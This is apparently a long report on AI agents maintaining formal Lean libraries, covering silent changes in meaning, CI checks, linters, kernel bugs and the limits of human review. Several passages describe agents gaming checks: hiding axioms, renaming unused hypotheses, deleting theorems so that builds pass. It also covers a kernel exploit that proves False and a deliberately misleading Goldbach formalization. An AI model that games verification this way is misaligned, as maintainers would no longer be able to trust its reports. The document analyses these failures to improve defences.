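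Some breaking changes are syntactic, such as renaming a function or adding a required input. Others are behavioral, meaning that callers use the function the same way but it does something different. The earlier repair to `to_cents` was behavioral because it kept the function's name and input but changed some results by replacing truncation with rounding.

Behavioral changes are common. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study by Kong and colleagues in which behavioral changes made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The figure leaves out changes that maintainers didn't recognize as breaking, which are more dangerous because nobody announces them. Many of the 43 detection methods that Chen and colleagues reviewed find syntactic breaks accurately, but coverage of behavioral breaks is limited.

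Lean is better protected than most software, because many changes to a definition break at least one proof. The 68.1% therefore doesn't measure how often meanings change silently in a formal library. But both fields have reliable tools for changes to names and inputs, and much weaker ones for changes in what a name means.

### Whether agents speed drift up

Agents could speed up drift by making more edits and adding more duplicates, but they could also slow it by making downstream code easier to keep up to date.

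The best comparison of agents and people comes from Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*. They searched Python pull requests for 17 patterns that can break client code, such as removing a public function or changing its parameters. The table shows the percentage of changed files with at least one such pattern.

| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
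| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better overall but worse at refactoring and maintenance, the work most likely to change existing definitions. This work can also be hard to spot. Ferdous and colleagues cite a study in which over 53% of agents' refactoring was in commits about something else.

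The study has important limits. It counts changes that could break client code, even if no one uses the changed function. Agents and people may also have taken on different tasks. The study covers only syntactic changes, so it would have missed the edits to `IsPrime` and `to_cents`.

The evidence on the size of agents' edits is also inconclusive. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend to be smaller and more localized than people's, which should limit the damage from each one, but Kraishan's data showed the opposite for Claude Code. The evidence on duplication is stronger, since Ma and colleagues found in a controlled test that agents reused less of their own earlier code as a project grew.

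Most of the evidence that agents can repair libraries with little human effort comes from individual projects. Ilin and Nugent's agent applied requested generalizations across many files, and Tau Ceti relies on agents to keep up with changes in Mathlib. Agents could save a lot of work. Baanen and colleagues report that moving Mathlib, then roughly a million lines, from Lean 3 to Lean 4 took people about 10 months of coordinated work, even with an automatic translator.

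During that move, contributors left a note wherever a faithful translation wasn't possible, describing the problem and their workaround. They wrote well over 5,000 such notes, and about 1,500 remained in 2025. A fast repair can lose this record, because an agent whose only goal is to make the build pass has no reason to leave a note.

A broken proof is often the only sign that a definition has changed. Chou noticed the change to `IsRegular.mul` because a proof failed, and then asked why. If an agent repairs such a proof within minutes and nobody looks at the cause, the library stays up to date but users may not learn that its meaning has changed. Fast repair clearly helps with code that no longer compiles, but there is little evidence yet that it helps with drift in meaning.

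## Automated checks on new contributions

Programs check a pull request before any reviewer reads it. Suppose an agent submits a pull request to a Lean library, and the request contains three flaws from earlier sections. It adds `BoundedFun`, a definition of boundedness that every function satisfies, and `EvenNat`, a narrow duplicate of Mathlib's `Even`. It also restricts `IsPrime` to primes greater than 3, repairs the proof broken by this change, and deletes the theorem that 2 is prime.

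### Compilation, `sorry` and axioms

CI compiles the library with the change. This catches type errors, misspelled names and any proof elsewhere that the change breaks. The agent has already dealt with the broken proofs, so its pull request compiles.

Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so compiling a stranger's code takes some care. Buzzard tested Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He wrote on Xena that his own machine quickly ran out of memory, and that the one Anthropic lent him had 500 gigabytes.

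CI also checks for `sorry` and for axioms beyond the standard ones. According to its documentation, Tau Ceti does this twice. It runs a quick check on the changed files, then a full audit before the merge that traces every axiom a theorem depends on, including through other results. The full audit is worth the extra time because Meta's agents hid axioms deep in their code.

The agent's pull request passes here too, because none of its flaws involves a missing proof or a new axiom. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI can very easily meet this standard by changing what a statement means.

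### Checking the proofs again

These checks rely on Lean's kernel, which accepted a false proof in July 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

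The bug involved types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by building an auxiliary one. If a parameter played no part in the type's elements, it dropped out of the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it, so an attacker could put an ill-formed expression in that parameter. Lean's front end would normally have rejected the expression, so the exploit sent its definition straight to the kernel.

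Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, did not protect against this, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the neglected parameter, but an unrelated bug let through an expression that the proof used. Nanoda's developers had just fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

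Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't start either. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

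Later evidence is more favorable to independent checkers. An OpenAI model specialized in security found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more ways to prove `False`, also found with OpenAI's models. Nanoda caught the exploits of one and missed another. The third depended on Lean's own runtime, which nanoda does not use. But these bugs were found by people looking for them, so Paulson may still be right about proofs submitted in good faith.

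The bugs cast little doubt on proofs people wrote in the ordinary way, because exploiting them takes deliberately constructed input. They matter more for agents, which may try anything that makes a proof pass. A library that accepts agents' work should therefore recheck it with current versions of several kernels. Lean's command `lake check --paranoid` now does this. One of the new kernels, con-leche, can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. However, de Moura acknowledges that external checking does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has over 50 million lines.

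However many kernels agree, they all check the statement as written. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. The trick works roughly like this:

```
def Goldbach : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 6 ≤ n →
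  ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q - n = 0
theorem goldbach : Goldbach :=
  fun _ _ h => ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

Karazoupis's version of the statement replaces p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the new equation for every n from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted this version, but 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers he tested.

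### Linters

Baanen and colleagues describe two kinds of linters in Mathlib. Syntax linters run on each command as the author writes it and can warn immediately. Environment linters run once, after Lean has processed everything, and inspect the definitions and theorems. In 2025, Mathlib had 26 syntax linters of its own, 10 more from packages it depends on, and 17 environment linters. Both kinds can use information Lean has computed about the code, such as the type of each expression.

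One environment linter, `simpNF`, checks the lemmas that the tactic `simp` uses to simplify expressions. It reports any lemma that can never apply because other lemmas always rewrite the expression first. Such a check needs the whole collection of lemmas, so it can't run on one command alone.

**Unused hypotheses.** The `unusedVariables` linter warns when a proof never uses one of its assumptions. Suppose the agent also proves that continuous functions with period 1 are bounded:

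```
theorem boundedFun_of_periodic (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hc : Continuous f)
    (hp : Function.Periodic f 1) : BoundedFun f :=
  fun x => ⟨|f x|, le_rfl⟩
```

The linter reports that the proof uses neither `hc` nor `hp`. Mathlib contributors usually welcome this warning, because deleting an unnecessary assumption makes a theorem more general. Here it is a sign that the definition is wrong, because without the two assumptions the theorem would imply that every function is bounded, which is false. A person would probably notice this, but an agent that is only trying to clear the warning can delete both assumptions or rename them `_hc` and `_hp`. Lean has offered the renaming as a one-click fix since August 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026).

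The linter's warnings also depend on which theorems the agent chooses to prove. If the agent proves only that the sine function is bounded, there is no unused assumption to report. The linter gives no warning about the restricted `IsPrime` either, because the old proof that primes other than 2 are odd still uses the condition p ≠ 2, even though the theorem no longer needs it.

A prototype linter called `papercut` flags subtraction of natural numbers unless a positivity assumption is in scope. For n − 1, knowing that n is positive is enough to rule out the problem. But a linter that accepted any positivity assumption would miss the error in the false Goldbach statement, because 6 ≤ n makes n positive while p + q − n can still be cut off at zero. Requiring a proof of n ≤ p + q would catch this error, but would also flag the many theorems where truncated subtraction is intentional.

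**Fragile proof steps.** The `flexible` linter looks for proofs that a later change to the library could easily break:

```
theorem add_zero_eq (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) : a + 0 = b := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

Suppose the tactic `simp` turns the goal into a = b, and `rw [h]` then replaces a with b. Baanen and colleagues call `simp` flexible because it works on many kinds of goals and its result depends on the lemmas available, whereas `rw` is rigid because it makes one specific replacement. If someone adds a lemma that lets `simp` rewrite a as something else, `rw` may no longer find an a to replace. The linter warns when a rigid tactic follows a flexible one on the same goal. Here the author can instead write `simpa using h`, which simplifies the goal and finishes the proof.

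This linter reduces maintenance work, but it checks only proofs, whose later failures are at least visible. A proof can pass the linter and still be about the wrong definition.

### Imports, duplicates and size limits

Lean can compile a file only after it has compiled everything the file imports, so unnecessary imports slow down the build. Mathlib's `shake` tool finds unused imports, and a linter warns when a file in one area of mathematics starts to depend on an unrelated area. On each pull request, a bot also lists changes to indirect imports, which gives reviewers some warning of name conflicts like the one that broke the CSLib proof about regular languages.

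Finding duplicates is harder. Baanen and colleagues mention tools that look for duplicate lemmas in Lean, Rocq and the Mizar proof assistant. A program can easily match two statements that differ only in their variable names. But a text comparison would not match `EvenNat`, which requires n = 2k, with `Even`, which requires n = r + r. A program could instead try to prove that two definitions are equivalent, which would work well for even numbers. For the two definitions of a type I maximal subgroup, it would have to find and apply a theorem about conjugate complements.

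Tau Ceti also limits the size of each change. A pull request can add at most 3,000 lines, remove at most 2,000 and touch at most 2,000 files, and a new Lean file can have at most 1,250 lines. Updates to a new version of Mathlib are exempt from the line limits. Tau Ceti also prohibits stacked pull requests, which build on unmerged ones.

These limits keep each review manageable, but they don't reduce the total amount of reading. Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem would need more than 4,300 pull requests. Splitting the work can also let a bad definition enter the library before the theorems that would expose it. And the limit on removed lines makes a large redesign, like those of Mathlib's type classes, harder to do in one step.

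### Mathlib's weekly debt report

Every week, a script also counts known problems across Mathlib, and a bot posts the totals and the changes since the previous week in the Lean community's online forum. The same script runs on each pull request, so reviewers can see whether the contribution adds to the count.

The best-known count is of porting notes, which describe imperfect translations from the move to Lean 4. In June 2023, *triage of "Porting notes"* (Morrison, 2023) estimated that there were about 7,500. The table gives some later totals from *Technical Debt Counters* (github mathlib4 bot, 2024).

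| Date | Porting notes | Compatibility flags | Uses of `erw` | Documentation exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2024 | 7,371 | 51 | 1,930 | 961 |
| July 28, 2025 | 1,445 | 3 | 815 | 361 |
| September 22, 2025 | 522 | 0 | 769 | 318 |
| December 15, 2025 | 505 | 0 | 657 | 261 |
| December 16, 2025 | 505 | 47 | 658 | 261 |

The number of notes hardly changed in the first year. It fell when particular people took on the work. Pietro Monticone classified the notes in early 2024, and Anne Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with over two thirds of them in the first quarter of 2025. Baanen removed hundreds more that summer. Part of the fall came from new features in Lean, which had made many of the notes obsolete.

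The count of `erw` comes closest to measuring design. `erw` is a version of `rw` that unfolds definitions when looking for a match, so frequent use often means that a definition lacks the lemmas its users need. Most of the other counts cover only problems that someone has marked. The agent's pull request would not increase any of the counts, because the agent doesn't know that `EvenNat` is a duplicate and has left no note about it.

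The count of compatibility flags shows how easily a total can mislead. These flags restore an older behavior of Lean when code doesn't work with the new one. The count reached zero in August 2025. In December, Jovan Gerbscheid pointed out that the library's configuration file, which the script didn't check, turned on two of them for the whole library. Morrison moved one to the places that needed it, and the count in the next report was 47. In February 2026, a new version of Lean required another compatibility flag in many files (Morrison, 2026, *Adapting Mathlib to v4.29.0-rc1*).

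### Optimizing for the checks

Baanen and colleagues warn that their debt report is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Contributors tend to work on the debt the report counts and neglect the rest. The community therefore keeps a separate list of problems that are hard to count, such as illogical folder structure and unwritten policies.

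Human contributors have already satisfied automated checks without achieving their purpose. Mathlib's CI requires a short description of each definition, but in *Call for help* (Rothgang, 2025), Buzzard complained that many descriptions only restate the name. When he looked up `HasFilteredColimitsOfSize`, he read, "Class for having all filtered colimits of a given size." He suspected that experts write such descriptions because CI demands one and they already know what the definition means.

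A count can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. The first debt report included 359 places where authors had turned off the `simpNF` linter. Yaël Dillies objected that this made it look as if authors should stop `simp` from using those lemmas, when the problem was a bug in the linter. Commelin agreed and fixed the bug. An agent told to reduce the count might well have changed the lemmas instead, which would have made `simp` less useful.

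Agents are likely to make this problem worse, because they often have little guidance besides the checks. Ilin and Nugent's agent cut the number of lines when told to, but its definitions stayed as narrow as before. Lean now has a command, `lake lint --code-quality`, that reports linter findings as machine-readable counts. The counts are useful for tracking a library over time, but they are also an easy target to give an agent.

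Tau Ceti's CI treats even informational messages from Lean as failures and checks for suppressed warnings. This blocks the easiest ways to hide a warning, but an agent can still delete the two assumptions in the theorem about periodic functions. The code would then pass these checks, and the theorem would be more general, but the definition it relies on would still be worthless.

### Merging by numerical score

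One proposal would go further and let a formula decide what to merge. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, was considering libraries that merge AI-written code without human review, where contributors might keep undoing each other's changes. The post suggests a cost roughly like this, and would merge only changes that lower it:

```
log(number of tokens) + log(number of linter violations)
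  + log(sum of the squared lengths of all proofs)
  + log(compile time)
```

Nobody could undo an improvement under this rule, because that would raise the cost again. Squaring the proof lengths penalizes long proofs. Suppose a file has two proofs, of 100 and 300 tokens, so the squares add up to 100,000. If an agent splits the longer proof into three lemmas of 110 tokens each, the file grows from 400 tokens to 430, but the sum of squares falls to 46,300. Adding the logarithms of the file length and the sum of squares is equivalent to multiplying the two, and their product falls by about half, so the library merges the change.

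This is an improvement if the lemmas are useful elsewhere. If they serve only that one proof, they are the kind of clutter that reviewers found in the agents' work on sphere packing and Grothendieck's theorem.

The formula has two worse problems. It takes the logarithm of the number of linter violations, so its value for a library with none is minus infinity, and no change can lower it further. Adding 1 to the count fixes this. The second problem is harder to fix. New theorems add tokens and compile time, which raise the value, so the rule would block most new mathematics, while deleting a theorem nearly always lowers the value.

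The formula can even favor an incorrect definition. If an agent replaced a correct definition of boundedness with `BoundedFun`, many proofs would shrink to one line and compile faster. A general definition, by contrast, often uses more tokens now and helps only later, when someone needs it.

The post anticipates some of this, predicting that the "optimal" library would be unconventional in unexpected ways and suggesting that the formula be adjusted as problems appear. It also notes that users want different things, and considers letting them submit their own formulas or vote on changes. But voting on what to value still requires judgment about design, which the formula was supposed to replace.

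A score of this kind makes sense for the narrower task of rewriting proofs without changing any definition or theorem statement. The kernel checks that the new proofs are valid, and a program can confirm that the statements are the same, so a shorter, faster proof is usually an improvement.

### What gets through

All three flaws in the agent's pull request can pass every one of these checks. Automated checks still help with such flaws, but much more with some than with others.

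Automated checks catch misdefinitions that match a recognizable pattern, such as a suspicious subtraction or an unused assumption. But no general rule would flag the swapped quantifiers in `BoundedFun`.

Speed is the best automatic evidence of design debt. A bot reports any Mathlib benchmark that changes by 5% or more, which can reveal a slow type class but not a narrow definition such as `EvenNat`.

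Better tools could help most with drift. Existing checks detect renamed lemmas, changed imports and broken proofs, so they catch a change of meaning only if it also causes one of these problems. But a program could list every theorem whose statement depends on an edited definition, since Yanahama and Sannai's tool already traces such dependencies. For the restricted `IsPrime`, the list would include the theorem about odd primes, even though its text and proof are unchanged. A reviewer would still have to decide whether the new meaning is acceptable.

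## Review by people

The agent's pull request, with `BoundedFun`, `EvenNat` and the restricted `IsPrime`, passes every automated check. In Mathlib and many software projects, a person then has to review it. Long before AI agents existed, researchers were studying what reviewers notice, mostly in ordinary software.

### What reviewers find

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects reviewers found in two settings. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software, and students in a university course reviewed 23 short Java programs. The study counted as a defect anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality.

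The company's reviewers reported 388 defects and the students 371. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the defects the company's reviewers found and 85% of those the students found made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect what the program did.

At the company, about a third of these maintainability defects concerned names, comments and other documentation, and 55% concerned the structure of the code. Some structural defects are visible in the code under review, such as a function that nothing calls. Reviewers can find others only if they know the surrounding system, such as a new function that duplicates an existing one. The company's reviewers sometimes noticed that the code needed a new class to remain easy to extend, but the students never did.

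Other studies found similar proportions. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified over 1,400 changes made during review in two projects, and about three quarters concerned maintainability. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect in what the code did, while at least half concerned maintainability.

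These shares cover only the defects reviewers found, so they don't measure what reviewers missed. Authors had usually tested their code before review, which removed many functional errors. The low share of functional defects could therefore mean that few were left.

Evidence from Microsoft suggests that reviewers have trouble finding defects. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers review code, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The programmers most often chose finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code (44%), but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logical slips, such as a wrong condition, and only 6 high-level problems.

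Bacchelli and Bird attribute this gap mainly to the difficulty of understanding someone else's change. The programmers they surveyed said that finding defects requires the most understanding of any review goal, followed closely by finding a better solution. Comments on style require much less. One interviewee complained that some reviewers "focus on formatting mistakes because they are easy".

Reviewers reliably find small maintainability problems, but whether they find deeper design problems depends on how well they know the code.

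### Review and later defects

Defects found after a release can show what reviewers missed. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied such defects in Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and in VTK and ITK, two packages for working with images. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They then estimated how this number varied with the amount of review, allowing for factors such as the component's size, complexity and earlier defects.

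Components tended to have more defects when people had reviewed a smaller share of their changes, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Components could also have defects when people had reviewed every change. In one release of Qt, this was true of 222 of the 254 components with later defects.

McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at components with complete review and asked how much the reviewers had participated. In all three releases they could test, components with more changes approved without discussion had more defects. In one Qt release, the model predicted five defects for a typical component if authors had approved at least 84% of its changes themselves. This is a worst-case figure because the model rounds every fraction up. A longer version of the study, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, also linked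 reviewers' expertise to software quality.

These are correlations, and teams that discuss their changes may also be more careful in other ways. The outcome measure includes only defects that somebody noticed and fixed within six months, so it would miss an unnoticed wrong definition in a shared library.

### Large changes and unfamiliar code

Reviewers also find fewer defects per line when they have more to read. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, the software entrepreneur Jason Cohen described a study at Cisco in which 50 developers did 2,500 reviews over ten months. Defects found per line dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* therefore recommends keeping reviews below 200 to 400 lines.

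This evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Cohen's company made the review tool that Cisco used. Conley explains in a blog post that the defects recorded in the tool were not reliable enough to analyze, so the study used the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for example because more of the code is repetitive.

Czerwonka and colleagues found a similar effect at Microsoft, but only in reviews of 20 or more files, where code authors rated a smaller share of comments as useful.

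Reviewers gave more useful comments on code they knew. Code authors considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, and 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review.

Agents make both problems worse because they can submit large amounts of code in areas that no reviewer knows. Tau Ceti limits each pull request to 3,000 added lines, but even that is 15 times the size at which the Cisco reviewers began to find fewer defects, although Tau Ceti uses AI reviewers.

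### Design problems and errors of meaning

Of the flaws in the agent's pull request, a reviewer is most likely to catch `EvenNat`. Anyone who works with Mathlib regularly knows `Even` and will ask why the library needs another version. Ilin and Nugent's expert found problems of this kind throughout the agent's work on Grothendieck's theorem. A reviewer who doesn't know the library may comment only on the name `EvenNat`.

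`BoundedFun` is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to work out what the two quantifiers mean in that order and compare the result with the usual definition.

The pull request shows the new condition in `IsPrime`, but the change is hard to evaluate because the reviewer has to find the theorems whose meaning it changes.

To find errors of meaning, reviewers can write down the textbook definition before reading the Lean version, then compare the two piece by piece. They can also test the Lean definition on an object that should fail it, such as f(x) = x for boundedness, and on the smallest cases, such as 0 or an empty list. These steps often take only a few minutes, and they would have exposed the error in `BoundedFun` and several of the errors in *Formal Conjectures*.

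But a written procedure helps only if people follow it. The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied had a checklist of 90 items, divided almost evenly between functional and maintainability defects. Reviewers did not actively use it, and some employees did not know it existed.

Lean reviewers have one advantage over reviewers of ordinary software. The kernel checks the proofs, so they can spend most of their time on definitions, statements and design.

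### How Mathlib reviews contributions

Mathlib has required review from the beginning. Baanen and colleagues explain that this is largely because choosing a good design takes expertise. Review also lets newcomers learn from experienced contributors.

Anyone may review a pull request. The community publishes guidelines on what to look for, from formatting to the choice of definitions, and holds regular meetings to review code together. Contributors with a record of useful reviews can join a group of official reviewers. When one of them considers a pull request ready, they comment `maintainer merge`, which notifies the maintainers. About 30 maintainers, who specialize in different areas of mathematics, make the final decision.

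Baanen and colleagues compare reviewers to a journal's referees and maintainers to its editors. In the year before their August 2025 paper, a reviewer had first approved about one in three of the pull requests that maintainers merged.

Much of the remaining work is matching each pull request with someone who can judge it. A program labels new contributions by area, such as topology or analysis, and a file lists each reviewer's expertise. An experimental system uses the labels and the file to suggest reviewers, taking into account how much work each person can handle. The labels also show which areas have the longest waits and therefore need more reviewers.

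A triage team makes sure nobody forgets a pull request. GitHub shows when someone last updated a request, but even a passing comment resets that date. Mathlib's volunteers therefore built their own dashboard, which adds up the time each request has spent waiting for review. In an example from the paper, a redesign in topology had waited 75 days.

Contributors can label simple pull requests "easy", and reviewers often look at these first. According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, a pull request generally doesn't qualify if it changes more than 25 lines, adds a definition, or alters an existing definition or theorem statement. This rule is sensible for catching misdefinitions and drift, because a one-line change to `IsPrime` can do more damage than hundreds of lines of new proofs.

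Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025. According to the contribution guide, there were just under 2,000 in September 2025, and review may take time. Some are waiting for their authors or for other pull requests, so fewer need a reviewer. In a post about AI contributions, thequantummilkman writes that the pool of open requests is still growing, partly because of AI tools, but acknowledges having no statistics over time.

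AI-written contributions can take more of the maintainers' time than they save. The guide states that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards. It tells people who don't want to learn Lean that a pull request from them would take the maintainers more effort than it is worth.

### What happens when output doubles

Mathlib's maintainers can leave a pull request waiting until someone has time to read it. A company under pressure to release software may instead review less carefully.

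*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached the target ten months later.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
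| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more developers submitting code, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each one. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting.

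Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after merging a pull request labeled as AI-written, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

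A stable revert rate is weak evidence about design and meaning. A revert happens only when someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change rather than fix it. In the billing package, nobody noticed the duplicate function `amount_in_cents` for months. By then, reverting the original pull request would have removed the whole refund feature, so the maintainer would have edited the function instead. `BoundedFun` causes no failure that would prompt a revert. Once other work depends on a poor definition, reverting it becomes impractical.

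There is also reason to expect little change in reverts when review becomes less thorough. If about three quarters of the problems reviewers find concern maintainability, then reviewing less mostly leaves a company with code that is harder to maintain. Few of these problems would ever have led to a revert, but they create extra work for whoever changes the code next.

Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyzed merged pull requests from 224 organizations. By June 2026, the number of comments people wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others.

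The human review rate could have fallen even if reviewers were working as hard as before. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so the rate would have dropped to about 35% if people had kept writing the same number of comments. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use still received a human review, as in 2024, compared with less than 30% of those from accounts that used automation to submit hundreds per quarter.

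In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests may be one reason. "Human review" can therefore mean that a person approved a change after reading an AI's explanation of it.

### Reviewer hours and agent output

Agents can produce more code than people can review. As a rough estimate of human capacity, assume that a person reviews at most 200 lines an hour, the limit McIntosh and colleagues took from earlier research on careful inspection, and spends six hours a week on review, the average Czerwonka and colleagues give for developers. One reviewer can then read at most 1,200 lines a week, and a group of 30, the size of Mathlib's maintainer team, can read at most 36,000.

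Mathlib grew from 1.9 million lines in August 2025 to 2.5 million in October 2026, about 10,000 lines a week. The table compares this growth with three bodies of AI-written code. It leaves out the 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate in the Fermat's Last Theorem code.

| Code | Lines | Reviewer hours | Time for 30 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of Mathlib's growth | 10,000 | 50 | 2 days |
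| Definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups | 5,600 | 28 | 1 day |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 10.5 million | 52,500 | 5.6 years |
| Axiom's Stacks library | 16 million | 80,000 | 8.5 years |

Reading the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 11 days that the agents took to write it would require about 5,600 reviewers.

These assumptions are optimistic about how much reviewers can do. Most of Mathlib's maintainers have teaching or other duties and may not have six hours a week for reviewing. The calculation also assumes that one person reads each line once, whereas pull requests often go through several rounds and many never enter the library. But it leaves out reviewers who aren't maintainers.

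Reviewers of Axiom's Stacks library could skip the proofs and read only the definitions and theorem statements, but this may not save time. If these make up a tenth of the lines, reading them at the speed of ordinary code would take 8,000 hours instead of 80,000, and 30 people could finish in about 10 months. But comparing a definition with its source is much slower than reading ordinary code, and at 20 lines an hour the review would still take 80,000 hours.

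The 28-hour estimate for the classification theorem is therefore also too low. At 20 lines an hour, the 5,600 lines would take 280 hours, and much of the work would require someone who knows the sporadic groups. A small group of experts could still finish the review within a few months. Human review is practical for the definitions behind one important theorem, even when it is impractical for an entire library.

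The gap is also much smaller when agents work for individual developers. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's monthly output would have taken 3.7 hours to review before the change and 13.5 hours in April 2026, if every pull request had been the median size. The real figures are probably higher, because a few very large pull requests can account for much of the code. But a company can plan for this kind of increase by giving people more time to review.

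### How well people spot errors in AI-written work

Even if there were enough reviewers, they might miss the errors. Planting known mistakes in AI-written definitions and counting how many of them experts notice would test this directly, but the available evidence is less direct.

The Python maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, so they saw problems that the tests missed. But that experiment didn't measure how many problems the maintainers missed.

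The audit of *Formal Conjectures* is more informative about missed errors, although it isn't specific to AI-written statements. It found 14 unfaithful statements in a sample of 100, despite expert review. This result doesn't show what share of errors the reviewers caught. They caught half if 28% of the statements were wrong when contributors submitted them, but almost none if 15% were.

Experts can also disagree about the same library, as they did about Meta's translated textbooks, possibly because they had looked at different books. Such disagreement makes a general statement that "experts checked the output" hard to interpret.

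Working with AI may also make people worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI weakened their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. These results may not apply to experienced maintainers, who already have these skills. But a library needs new reviewers, and people normally learn to review by writing code themselves.

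Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether the people responsible for AI-written work still understand it. Independent auditors would choose a sample of a laboratory's research contributions and ask those responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody could explain an important part, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on it until someone could. Auditing a sample takes much less time than reviewing everything, and the prospect of an audit gives people a reason to read what they approve.

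The same idea could help a shared library with questions of design. A contributor who can't say why a definition covers only natural numbers probably never considered the alternatives. It would work less well for errors of meaning, because the person responsible for `BoundedFun` might correctly explain what a bounded function is and never notice that the code defines something else. To catch that, the auditor would have to ask about the Lean definition line by line.

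## Review by AI models

Agents can write far more code than people can read, so some libraries now use AI models as reviewers too. The clearest example is Tau Ceti, where people write the plans and review criteria and AI does the reviewing.

### How Tau Ceti reviews a pull request

Once a pull request has passed the automated checks, AI models review it against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Tau Ceti's documentation lists separate rubrics for scope, correctness, reuse, attribution, API design, generality, placement, naming, documentation, proof quality and deprecation. The possible verdicts are "block", "changes requested" and "approval". Contributors can answer the comments if they disagree or push new commits if they agree, and either can lead to an updated review.

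The models follow adversarial rubrics and look for misformalizations, vacuous statements and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which means moving a difficulty elsewhere instead of resolving it. For example, an agent that can't prove a hard lemma might make the lemma a condition of a definition. The main theorem then follows easily, but nobody can show that anything meets the definition.

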